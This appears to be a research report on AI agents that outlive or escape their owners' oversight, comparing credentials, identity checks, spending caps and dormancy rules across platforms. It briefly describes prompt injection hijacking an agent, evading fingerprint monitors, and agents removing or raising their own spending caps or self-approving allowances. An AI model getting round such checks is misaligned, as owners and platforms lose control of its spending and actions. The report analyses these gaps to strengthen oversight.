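Own is the set of recorded owner-agent pairs, and Del is the set of delegations. A smart-contract wallet is a program on a blockchain that releases funds only under fixed conditions. The paper proves that such a wallet will carry out an action if and only if the formula is true, provided that fewer than a third of the computers running the blockchain are faulty.

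The proof looks sound to me as far as it goes, but nothing in the formula depends on Alice being alive. If she dies, then under the formula she still owns the agent, and her delegation still exists and hasn't been revoked. Only the end date would stop the agent. In Ramil and colleagues' example, the delegation runs from 1 January to 31 December 2025, so if Alice died on 2 January, her agent could keep trading for almost a year.

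If credentials lasted only one week, the agent would stop within a week of Alice's last signature. But she would have to sign 52 a year and would be tempted to automate the signing, as developers automate token renewal for X's bots. If the agent or a script can use her key, a current credential no longer shows that she is still there. She would have to keep the key somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on a phone that unlocks with her face.

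Revocation has a similar weakness, because the person expected to revoke the credential has gone. Ramil and colleagues add a waiting period for large actions, so that a revocation has time to reach the blockchain before the money moves. The wait helps if Alice is watching, but after her death it helps only if she had given someone else the power to revoke.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, describes the same problem with ordinary access tokens. A token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed, and the services that accept it typically have no direct channel back to the issuer. A standard called the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol partly fixes this by alerting services as soon as the issuer withdraws access, but someone must first discover that the owner has gone.

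### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a current credential from a living owner doesn't prove that the agent is doing what the owner wants. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and starts following instructions hidden in it. Its token is still correctly signed, its model hasn't changed, and every cryptographic check passes. Hundreds of instances can also present themselves as the same agent by using copies of one credential.

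Ramil and colleagues try to detect some of this with fingerprints. The registry stores a hash, a short code computed from the model's files, along with the agent's normal behaviour, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests. If a trading agent that should answer in under 200 milliseconds starts taking 220, the system flags it. They acknowledge that an attacker can avoid detection by keeping every monitored measure within its tolerance. A hijacker who changes only where the money goes might well do this. The hash would also work poorly for an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched among models from several providers.

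Accountability weakens further when agents delegate work to other agents. If Alice's agent passes a job to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, each should receive narrower permissions than the one before. According to Otsuka and colleagues, once such a chain is three or four steps long, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised which agent to do what. A platform might know which agent it is dealing with but be unable to trace it to Alice.

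Most organisations are far from facing these problems because they haven't given their agents separate identities. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, the company can't tell from the key which agent acted or which employee set that agent up.

### Proving that the owner authorised an action

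A login is the simplest evidence that a person approved an action, but agents have made that evidence much weaker. An agent that works inside its owner's browser may send a website the same cookies and device signals as the owner. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) therefore advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human took the action.

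In an "on-behalf-of" flow, an agent exchanges its owner's token for a new one with separate fields for the owner and the agent. A service can then see that Alice's agent made a request, rather than Alice herself. But the agent can present the token even when Alice is unavailable or has died, so the two fields are mostly useful for working out afterwards what happened.

Asking the owner to approve each action is a much better test of whether they are still there. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which an agent sends a request to the owner's identity provider before acting. The provider sends a prompt to the owner's phone, and the agent gets its token only after the owner approves. An abandoned agent would fail at its first request, unless it could approve the prompt itself.

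People set up agents so that they don't have to press buttons. Otsuka and colleagues argue that consent given by pressing a button can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. In practice, a platform has to limit consent prompts to a few important moments, and an abandoned agent that never reaches one of those moments will never trigger a prompt.

### "Know Your Agent" in practice

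"Know your agent", or KYA, has become a popular name for schemes that combine these checks. Loosemore says that for any important request, a service should check who sent it, whether the person allowed that exact action and the permission is still current, and whether the request meets the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a new confirmation before an irreversible action. He says KYA is neither a detector nor a single product. He emphasizes the service's own limits because they still work when an agent doesn't identify itself, and he expects that many agents won't.

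In Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, the identity company Sumsub says its software detects automated activity, estimates how risky it is, and can require a liveness test from the person authorising the agent. Sumsub suggests doing this when a customer signs up, when control of an account changes, and before high-value payouts. The article gives no figures for how much automation the software misses or how many real people it challenges by mistake.

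If Sumsub's product works as described, it would stop an abandoned trading agent at the first large withdrawal, which is a sensible point to do so. It would probably never challenge the rainfall agent whose owner has died, because that agent makes no payments.

Sam Altman's company World scans people's eyes to check that each is a unique human, and gives them a credential called a World ID. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, which draws on a World press release, the company's AgentKit lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare, so a seller can ask an agent for both payment and proof that a human is behind it.

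World expanded AgentKit in June. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported that users connect their proof of human, generate an API key and link an agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. These steps show that a unique human was there when someone set the agent up. Unless World or the seller later asks that person to verify again, the proof could keep working after their death, as Alice's year-long credential would. For now, low sign-up may be a bigger limitation than expiry. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up.

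### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, recorded who owned each agent but checked very little. Owners claimed their agents by posting from an X account, and Moltbook stored the owner's X name and handle and an email address. This loosely tied each claimed agent to whoever controlled the X account.

Within days, the security company Wiz found that a mistake in Moltbook's set-up let anyone read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database held only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how fast someone could register agents, so a simple loop could create millions. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

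The number of agents per owner probably varies widely around the average of 88, since a few people registering agents in loops could account for most of the registrations. Many of the agents may never have done anything after signing up. Still, someone with hundreds of agents is unlikely to follow what each is doing, and Moltbook couldn't tell from its records which agents an owner checked every day and which had been forgotten.

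Moltbook's records couldn't show who controlled an agent. The exposed data included the API key for every agent on the site, and anyone with a key could post and send messages as that agent without changing the owner's name in the database. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook finished fixing it about three hours later.

Meta bought Moltbook in March and hired its two founders (Fortune, 2026). New terms of service followed within days. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) compares them with the five short rules they replaced. Under the old rules, agents were responsible for what they posted, and humans were supposed to monitor and manage them. The new terms give agents no legal standing and make users "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do, whether the agents "act autonomously or otherwise" (quoted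 in AIChief, *Moltbook's New AI Rules*).

The new terms are clearer about liability, and they reasonably drop the idea that software can be responsible for its own posts. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* argues more cynically that users are responsible for their agents because the companies don't want to be. The terms don't help to establish whether an owner is still there. A user who accepted them and then died is still solely responsible on paper. Someone with a grievance could perhaps pursue the estate, but heirs who don't know about the agent can't switch it off.

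Moltbook still requires an X account to sign up, so its identity check is only as good as X's. In June its front page listed about 2.9 million registered agents, with roughly 207,000 (7%) labeled as human-verified.

### Having a name and getting an answer

If the owners of the two rainfall agents had both shown a passport when they signed up, the platform would have two genuine names, but it wouldn't know which owner would still reply. An identity check gives the platform someone to contact, but the platform has to contact that person to find out whether they will answer.

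If the owner has died, a platform that has the correct name can still look for a relative or an employer, which it can't do with only a free email address. But identity records go out of date when people move or change their phone numbers and when companies dissolve, and the platform usually finds out only when it tries to get in touch.

Identity checks are probably more useful against owners who are hiding than against owners who are gone. MJ Rathbun's operator was alive and could have stopped the agent at any time. If GitHub had had the operator's verified name, a letter might have ended the matter quickly. The operator might also have supervised the agent more carefully from the start, knowing that GitHub could identify them. A dead operator could not have answered a letter or supervised the agent.

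All of this assumes that the name belongs to the operator. An operator can borrow or invent an identity, and the platform may then contact someone who has never heard of the agent, or reach nobody.

### The privacy objection

Requiring every agent's owner to prove who they are would create large stores of personal data about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. Moltbook's database exposed the email addresses of agents' owners and of 29,631 people who had signed up for a forthcoming product, and Wiz also found an exposed table called "identity_verifications". If Moltbook had collected passports, it might have leaked those too. Some people, such as a dissident whose bot republishes banned news, also have good reasons to run an agent anonymously.

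Strict checks could also lead people to avoid oversight. Otsuka and colleagues observe that when companies block agents that lack official credentials, employees move legitimate agents to unmonitored channels. Hobbyists and small open-source projects would have the most trouble complying because they have no staff to manage credentials. They may also be among the most likely to lose interest in an agent, so strict checks could make it harder to monitor the agents that most need it.

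The usual reply is that platforms can run more checks while collecting less personal information. Loosemore wants services to be able to enforce a person's instructions without requiring more information about that person than they need. In the design by Ramil and colleagues, an agent dealing with an auditor can reveal only its own identifier and its owner's. Otsuka and colleagues suggest strong checks only for high-risk decisions, which would exempt most hobby projects.

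A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true, such as that they hold a valid credential, without revealing the data behind it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that these proofs don't hide the pattern of checks. Each check can leave a record of when it happened and who requested it, and together these records may reveal a great deal about what an organisation's agents are doing. Investigators want to link the records, but privacy requires keeping them separate, and Otsuka and colleagues found no framework that meets both needs.

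Credentials that prove personhood without a name, such as a World ID, are the most interesting option for agent accounts. A platform that accepted them could limit how many agents one person may register, which would have made Moltbook's registration numbers very different. It could also ban someone permanently without learning who they are. To detect absent owners, it could ask the same anonymous person to verify again every few months and pause the agent if they didn't.

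The platform needs a name or some other contact to find someone who could take over the agent. As a compromise, a third party could hold the name and release it only if the owner stops responding or a court orders it. This would keep the name out of the platform's database, but the third party's database would then be a target for theft.

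## Spending caps on agents

A spending cap is a limit on an agent's spending, enforced by a company or program outside the agent. An instruction to stay under $50 is not a cap, because the agent might misread it, ignore it or, in OpenClaw's case, edit it. A platform can enforce a cap without getting an answer from anyone, so a cap can still restrict an agent whose owner has gone. However, most caps reset on a schedule without the owner's involvement, so they limit what the agent spends in each period but not its total spending.

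### Kinds of cap

A per-transaction cap limits the size of each payment but not total spending, so an agent that may pay $5 at a time can still pay $5 a thousand times. A session cap limits total spending during a session, a temporary permission that may last an hour or several months. Model and cloud providers mostly use monthly caps. A lifetime cap covers everything the agent spends under one permission and never resets. Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, offers lifetime caps on payment cards, with a maximum total, a maximum number of transactions and an expiry date.

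How quickly a cap takes effect depends on who enforces it. A wallet or card network can check the amount and refuse the payment before the money moves. A model provider doesn't know exactly what a reply will cost until the model has finished writing it, and then has to add up the charges from many requests. Its caps therefore usually take effect a little late.

### Google's monthly caps

Google Cloud launched spend caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service within one project, where a project groups a customer's resources and bills for a piece of work. Customers can use the caps on Google's agent platform, the Gemini API, and two services that run programs on demand, but not on ordinary virtual machines.

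Google estimates a project's costs at list price because the real figures can take more than a day to arrive. It emails all billing administrators and project owners when the estimate reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and the customer can't change who gets these emails. Once the estimate passes the cap, Google pauses new requests to the capped service but lets requests already in progress finish. The customer pays for anything the agent spends before the pause takes effect, so Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the most the customer is willing to spend.

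The spending total returns to zero and the service resumes on the first day of the next month, even if no one has read the emails. An administrator can also lift the cap early. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount.

The launch announcement, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026), instead says that a block stays in place until someone lifts it with a click. Such a cap would be a fairly good test for a missing owner, because an abandoned agent would stay blocked. But the documentation is probably the better guide to how the product works, because it explains the automatic restart in several places, including what happens if the customer takes no action.

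An OpenClaw agent that runs on a Google virtual machine and calls Gemini might reach its spending cap on the 25th of the month. Its requests to Gemini then fail, but the virtual machine keeps running and adding to the bill, and the scheduler still wakes the agent every 30 minutes. On the first of the next month, requests start working again, within about an hour by Google's estimate, and the agent resumes work without human intervention.

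Companies can also remove caps by accident. If someone moves a project to a different billing account, Google Cloud deletes the project's caps and lifts any in force. A company that moves a departed employee's projects this way could therefore remove the limits on an agent it doesn't know about.

Google has a separate cap for developers who use the Gemini API through its AI Studio site. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) describes it as a monthly dollar limit on a project, with a delay of about ten minutes. The limit stays on until the owner changes it or turns it off. If a customer sets both caps, whichever receives the cost data first blocks the Gemini API for the whole project.

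Google also caps each billing account's monthly spending and raises the cap automatically as the account spends more and builds up a good payment history. An abandoned agent with a working card pays its bills on time, so Google may well raise its cap. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes a similar system.

### OpenAI's hard caps

OpenAI lets customers cap monthly spending for a single project or a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which only sends a notification, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The customer has to turn on the hard limit. Spending can go slightly over it, and the limit resets with the next monthly cycle unless someone raises or removes it sooner. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that a program can delete an organisation's hard limit by sending a request with an administrator's key, so an agent that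 holds such a key could remove its own cap.

Customers have complained that OpenAI took hard caps away and later brought them back. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the return. It presents hard spend limits as a new feature added on 22 July, but OpenAI had offered them before. Willison, in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*, quoted the settings page for an earlier project cap, under which OpenAI would reject any requests above the monthly amount.

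The removal is harder to date because the evidence comes from customers on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a customer reported that their organisation-wide cap had become an alert without notice, and someone replied that projects could still have a cap. In a later thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer said OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project caps were now only notifications too. In a third thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one user said that no hard cap had worked for about a year. Another said that theirs had worked until five days earlier, and reported that a project with a $1,000 cap had just spent $1,800.

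OpenAI restored hard caps in July 2026, but it seems to have removed them in stages before that, and some may have stopped working in 2025. An attentive owner could respond by watching the bills more closely or moving to another provider. If the owner had set a hard cap and then died, OpenAI would have replaced the cap with an email notification that the owner could not read. Restoring hard caps wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI also reinstated the old settings automatically, because otherwise somebody has to turn the hard limit on.

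### Caps on agents' wallets

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026 so that agents could hold and spend cryptocurrency. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) lists two spending limits, one per transaction and one per session. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the wallet checks both limits before any transaction goes through. The private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, where the agent can't reach them, so a confused or hijacked agent can't use them to get around the limits.

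Coinbase also lets these agents trade on its Base network without paying network fees, so that they don't get stuck when the fee money runs out. That removes one way an abandoned crypto agent might have stopped by accident. Reppel and Nickerson also expect agents to earn money and pay for their own computing, and neither of their spending limits sets an end date for that.

Amazon offers spending caps in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a session with an expiry time and an optional budget. In its example, an agent may spend up to $100 within 60 minutes. AWS denies further payments once the session expires or the budget is spent. According to TechInformed, AWS said it enforces the limits at the infrastructure layer, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

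Every session must have an expiry time, but a human does not have to open the next one. AWS provides an automatic option that creates a new session, or reuses an existing one, with a default spending limit, so that developers do not have to keep creating sessions by hand. For an agent with no owner, a $100 cap per session does not limit its total spending, because a script can keep starting sessions.

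Circle, which issues the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC, requires anyone setting spending limits on its agent wallets to set one per transaction, one per day, one per week and one per month. To change them, the user must enter a code that Circle emails to the address for the agent's session. This is a sensible precaution unless the agent can read that mailbox, in which case it could perhaps raise its own limits.

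### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy, and it can carry the spending limit with it from one merchant to the next. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for mandates that Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out how a purchase works when the user is away:

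1. The agent draws up the conditions, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that a language model isn't allowed to control, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The result is an open mandate.
3. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a closed mandate for that particular purchase with its own key.
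4. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions in the open mandate. If it doesn't, they refuse it.

AP2's spending conditions can include a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, and permission to repeat a payment at some frequency. One example allows a monthly payment up to 12 times, but the maximum number of repeats is optional, and so is the expiry date. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task, but a careless user could approve a monthly payment with no budget and no end date. The protocol would then let the agent keep paying long after the user had died.

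A merchant that isn't sure what the user wanted can send the purchase back for the user to approve in person. This would immediately stop an abandoned agent, but only if the merchant has doubts, and a merchant that has delivered the same printer ink every month for two years probably won't. Mastercard likewise leaves merchants to judge whether a purchase under its own mandate system, Verifiable Intent, needs more confirmation.

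Visa's rules are stricter about dates. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a guide for companies whose agents pay through Visa, requires both a maximum amount and an end time. The request must also include how and when the customer was verified. Weekly repeats are optional. The permission eventually expires even if the agent never comes near the maximum, but the guide's example allows up to $10,000, so an agent could still spend a lot before then.

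A limit that covers many purchases is harder to enforce than a limit on a single purchase, because somebody has to keep the running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Its first three purchases are within the limit and the fourth would exceed it, but the card is still valid and the fourth shop cannot know about the other three. EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework on 1 September for a shared service that would track a customer's instructions and whether they are still in force.

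Such a service could also be a useful place to record an owner's death, since one update would reach every merchant and payment company that used it. But Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out that the draft creates no requirements yet. Someone would also still have to report the death.

### How long the money lasts

If an agent's costs and income are steady, the time until its balance runs out, its runway, is

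days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

The formula applies only while the agent costs more than it earns. An agent with a balance of $600 and costs of $8 a day lasts 600 ÷ 8 = 75 days if it has no income. If it earns $3 a day, it loses $5 a day and lasts 120 days. If it earns $8 a day or more, its balance never runs out.

Suppose the owner had set a monthly cap of $300. The agent spends $240 in a 30-day month, so it never reaches the cap. An agent that costs $12 a day reaches the cap on day 25, pauses for the last five days, and starts again the next month. The table compares a monthly cap with a lifetime cap of $600 on gross spending, which is everything the agent pays out, regardless of what it earns. It assumes that months have 30 days, that the agent starts on the first of the month, and that reaching a cap pauses all of the agent's costs.

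| Daily cost | Daily income | No cap | $300 monthly cap | $600 lifetime cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | $0 | 75 days | 75 days | 75 days |
| $8 | $3 | 120 days | 120 days | 75 days |
| $8 | $8 or more | No end | No end | 75 days |
| $12 | $0 | 50 days | 55 days | 50 days |

In the last row, the monthly cap makes the $12 agent last five days longer, because the agent can't spend money while it is paused. This suits an owner who wants to ration a budget, but it is the wrong result if the owner has gone and the aim is to stop the agent.

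Because the lifetime cap counts gross spending, an agent spending $8 a day reaches it on day 75, whatever it earns. If the cap counted spending minus income, the same agent would reach it on day 120 if it earned $3 a day, and never if it earned $8 a day.

Caps work much better when something goes wrong suddenly. Suppose the agent gets into a loop and starts spending $200 a day from an account that keeps refilling. Without a cap, it would spend $6,000 in a month. The $300 cap would stop it on the second day, with a small overshoot, and most owners could survive losing $300 a month. Providers designed their caps for this, and they very likely help. They limit how fast an agent can lose money without checking whether anyone still wants it to run.

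### Automatic top-ups

A prepaid balance that nobody refills is a simple lifetime cap. According to OpenAI's billing page, as a customer quotes it in *I'd like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well*, requests stop when the balance reaches $0. The agent can then continue only if someone decides to pay again.

Automatic top-ups remove that decision. When the balance gets low, the provider charges the owner's card and the agent keeps running. The balance in the runway formula then becomes whatever the card will pay instead of $600, and the $8-a-day agent can spend $2,920 a year. In *Pricing page*, a forum thread from the period without hard caps, a user complained that with automatic recharging OpenAI stopped only once it had "maxed your card".

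OpenAI customers can set a monthly limit on automatic recharging, which one user in the thread about missing buttons thought was the only real control left at the time. Its weakness, like that of any monthly cap, is that it resets every month. Hard limits have since returned, but a user warns in a reply in *Track usage and spend by API key* that recharging stays on by default when a customer sets one, and that usage can run 10–20% over the limit. That range comes from a single user, and OpenAI describes the overshoot as small.

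Top-ups can also be a warning sign if someone sees them. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a customer says a former developer at their company abused an API key. The customer noticed because the account had refilled twice in less than 24 hours instead of about once a month, and stopped the abuse after 108 million tokens. The account usually cost about $200 a month, but OpenAI would have allowed it to spend $200,000. If the customer had died or stopped reading the receipts, the abuse might have continued until the card reached its limit.

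### Caps that cover only one provider

A provider can cap only the spending on its own service. Suppose the $8 agent pays $1 a day for its virtual machine, $4 to one model provider and $3 to another. In a 30-day month the providers charge $30, $120 and $90, for a total of $240. If the owner has set a $150 cap at each, no cap is reached, and the three together would allow $450.

An agent that reaches a cap may also continue through another model provider. An operator who uses several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, can set up the agent to switch automatically when one returns an error. Reaching a cap would then change which company gets paid and perhaps how well the agent writes. Google's caps are narrower still because each covers only one project, so an agent that uses two Google projects needs two caps.

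An owner can get around this by paying for everything from one card or wallet that has its own lifetime cap. This is probably the most useful precaution a hobbyist can take today. Service may continue after the cap is reached, because a provider that bills at the end of the month may supply weeks of service before it discovers that the card no longer works. The cap also fails if the agent has income that goes to another account, or if it runs on a computer in the owner's home, where the only bill is for electricity.

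Even if a cap covered all of an agent's spending, the platform would learn little from it about the harm the agent was doing. MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer probably cost very little to write. An agent can insult people, leak files or submit bad code for months without spending an unusual amount, and a tight budget may only lead its operator to choose a cheaper model.

### Caps that a person has to renew

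Only a cap that runs out and needs a person to renew it responds to an absent owner. What matters is who or what can make money available again:

| Control | What lets spending resume | Does this need a person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud monthly cap | The first day of the next month | No |
| OpenAI hard limit | The next monthly cycle | No |
| AWS payment session | A new session | No, software can create one |
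| AP2 mandate with an expiry date | A new approval on a trusted surface | Yes |
| Prepaid balance without top-ups | A new payment | Yes, unless the agent earns money and can pay it in |

The blockchain company Polygon lets owners cap what an agent can spend from its wallet. According to Polygon's *Setup and wallets*, the owner sets a cap for each currency, such as 50 USDC, then opens a link in a browser, reviews the limits and enters a six-digit code. The agent can then spend within those limits for six months without further approval. When the session expires, the owner has to approve a new one.

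As with Alice's year-long credential, an agent whose owner dies can keep operating until the end date. If deaths fall at random within the six months, the agent has about three months left on average. Its income does not change the end date.

The approval may be easier to fake than Polygon intends. The six-digit code appears in the terminal, the text window where the program runs, so an agent with terminal access may be able to read it. If the agent can also control a browser, it might be able to open the link and approve its own allowance. AP2's trusted surface is better designed in this respect because it keeps language models out of the approval step and has the user authenticate.

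A renewable cap needs a time limit as well as an amount, because cheap agents can run for years before reaching the cap, and owners are most likely to forget them. An agent that spends $8 a day reaches a $600 lifetime cap in 75 days, which is a reasonable interval between renewals. A rainfall agent that costs ten cents a day would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

A cap of this kind will also stop agents whose owners are still active but are on holiday or missed an email. This is a nuisance for a hobby project, but it could be an expensive failure for a business that answers customers through an agent, which is presumably why Google and OpenAI restart service automatically. To avoid interruptions, owners would also choose the highest amount and the longest period on offer.

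A provider could reduce the damage by keeping the automatic restart in most cases and requiring a person to restart a project only when it has hit its cap several months in a row without anyone logging in. Google already knows when a cap triggers and whether someone lifts it by hand. This rule would catch the $12 agent, but the provider would still need a date-based check for agents like the $8 one that never reach their caps.

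When a renewable cap runs out, it stops only the spending it covers. After a Polygon session expires, the money stays in the wallet, and anyone who can get a new session approved can spend it unless a platform freezes it. The agent may keep posting and sending email as long as another account pays for its model and machine.

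## Dormancy rules and what they count as activity

A dormancy rule restricts or closes an account after a set period without activity, regardless of how much the agent spends. In principle, it could stop the rainfall agent that spends ten cents a day and would take 16 years to reach a lifetime cap. But it rarely would, because most dormancy rules count anything that happens on the account as activity, and a running agent does something there every day.

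### How a dormancy rule works

The platform first chooses an event that shows the account is in use, such as a login, a payment or a commit (a saved change to a code repository). It then measures how long ago the last one happened:

idle time = today's date − date of the last event that counts

When an account has been idle for the full waiting period, the platform usually sends a notice, then restricts the account, and may delete it much later. An owner can normally reverse a restriction but often can't reverse a deletion, so the time between them is often the last chance to object.

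Which events count as activity matters far more than the length of the waiting period. If sign-ins count, an agent that signs in every night is never idle for more than a day, so neither a 60-day rule nor a ten-year rule would stop it. Cutting the waiting period to a week would only stop more agents that are temporarily inactive.

### Microsoft's policy for idle agents

Many companies manage logins and permissions through Microsoft's Entra, whose Agent ID service gives each AI agent its own identity. Microsoft sees dormant agents as a risk because they can keep their access long after anyone needs them. When a customer asked in March how to notify the owners of agents unused for 30 days, Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, didn't support this yet.

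Microsoft introduced a policy roughly like this in the autumn. According to *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026), it requires no premium licence, and administrators can exclude seasonal agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, a year after disabling it. The policy is still in preview, and an administrator has to turn it on.

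Administrators can also name fallback recipients for the notices, which is sensible because the owner of an idle agent may well have left the company. After Microsoft disables an agent, an owner or administrator has to re-enable it. The agent's sponsor, the person accountable for its purpose and for whether it continues, can disable it but can't re-enable it.

How well the policy works against abandoned agents depends on what Microsoft counts as activity. Microsoft most likely counts sign-ins by the agent itself, because that is how its equivalent for human staff works. Devicebase, which republishes Microsoft's release notes, describes workflows that act when a user goes too long without signing in.

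An agent that works on behalf of a signed-in user presents a token whose subject is the user, not the agent. If Microsoft counts only sign-ins under the agent's own identity, an assistant that always works this way could appear idle and lose its access while people are using it.

### An idle agent and a busy one

Suppose a company turns the policy on and has two agents. The first prepares the annual accounts every January and does nothing for the rest of the year. Its owner, an accountant, checks its work closely and answers every notice within the hour. The second sorts suppliers' invoices every night. Its owner dies on 31 January 2027, the same day the accounts agent finishes its work. If sign-ins by the agent are what count, and nobody intervenes, this follows:

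| Date | Accounts agent, attentive owner | Invoice agent, no owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 April 2027 | Idle for 60 days, so Microsoft notifies the owner | Idle for less than a day, so nothing happens |
| 1 May 2027 | Idle for 90 days, so Microsoft disables it | Nothing happens |
| 30 April 2028 | Idle for 455 days, so Microsoft deletes it | Nothing happens |

The accountant can prevent this by asking an administrator to exclude the agent. But nobody at the company gets a warning about the invoice agent, because the fallback recipients get notices only about idle agents. It may keep sorting invoices for years, perhaps by rules that stopped making sense when the company changed suppliers.

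The policy is still useful because a stranger with an old key can't simply restart an idle agent that Microsoft has disabled. Microsoft evidently designed it for forgotten projects, and it should work well on those. But its inactivity test doesn't measure whether the agent has an owner. In its March reply, Microsoft rightly listed "inactivity" and "missing owner" as separate conditions that a company could write rules for.

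### Wikipedia's two clocks

Wikipedia has had unattended bots for far longer than most platforms have had AI agents. Its bot policy requires each bot to have its own account, with a user page that prominently identifies the operator's account, so Wikipedia can measure the operator's activity separately from the bot's. As worded in May 2024, the policy withdraws a bot's authorisation when neither the bot nor its listed operator has made an edit or other logged action for two years.

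Wikipedia gives a week's notice on the operator's talk page and on a noticeboard for bots before a bot's approvals expire. The bot then also loses the flag that hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. An operator who returns has to apply again from the beginning to regain approval.

With b for the bot's idle time and o for the operator's, the rule applies when

min(b, o) ≥ 2 years

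Wikipedia's rule uses the shorter of the two periods of inactivity, so activity by either the bot or its operator preserves the authorisation. A bot that edits every day would stay authorised even if its operator had been dead for a decade. Wikipedia has the information it would need to find such a bot, but the rule requires the bot to be idle too.

The table compares Wikipedia's approach with a rule that measures only one of the two.

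| Agent | Owner | Rule that measures the agent | Rule that measures the owner | Rule that requires both to be idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | Active | Keeps access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Idle | Active | Loses access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Busy | Gone | Keeps access | Loses access | Keeps access |
| Idle | Gone | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access |

Of the three rules, only the middle one stops an active agent that has no owner. Wikipedia's rule is the most lenient, which is easy to defend for an encyclopedia. A bot that has correctly repaired links since 2014 is useful whether or not its operator still edits, and volunteers can block it if it starts to break things.

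Wikipedia relies on its editors to discover missing operators. As a condition of running a bot, operators must answer questions about it promptly or make sure that someone else will, and they shouldn't reply from the bot's account. This is a better check than writing to an email address that an agent may be reading, because the reply has to come from a different account. But it works only if somebody writes to the operator, and people rarely do that when a bot is working well.

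Wikipedia does base its inactivity rules for human administrators on the person's own activity. According to its inactive administrators page, they lose their powers after a year without an edit or logged action, or if they have made fewer than 100 edits in five years. Wikipedia notifies them a month beforehand and again a few days before. If an editor's death is verified, Wikipedia removes all advanced permissions from the account. The operator of a bot with administrator powers must already be an administrator, so an operator's loss of those powers could perhaps put the bot's powers in question as well.

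### GitHub's 60-day limit

GitHub's scheduled workflows let users run programs on its machines at set times, as often as every five minutes. They are a cheap way to wake an agent. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, GitHub automatically disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity.

The guide doesn't define repository activity, so users have worked it out by trial and error. According to the documentation for *warn workflow about to be disabled action*, a tool that warns people before the deadline, only commits to the main branch count. Commits by software almost certainly count too, because other tools depend on this. *Keepalive Workflow* adds a dummy commit once the latest commit is 50 days old, so the scheduled job can run indefinitely. *Keep Alive*, a similar tool from the Italian state-owned payments company PagoPA,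 makes an empty commit under the name "Keepalive", with the message "Keeping the repository alive".

If the dead owner's rainfall agent runs as a scheduled workflow in a public GitHub repository, its fate depends on where it puts its summaries. If it saves each one to the main branch, it resets the 60-day inactivity count every morning and never stops. If it posts them on X and saves nothing to the repository, GitHub disables it after 60 days. The living hydrologist's agent would stop on the same day under the same arrangement, because its owner hasn't touched it since spring either, but the hydrologist would presumably notice and turn it back on.

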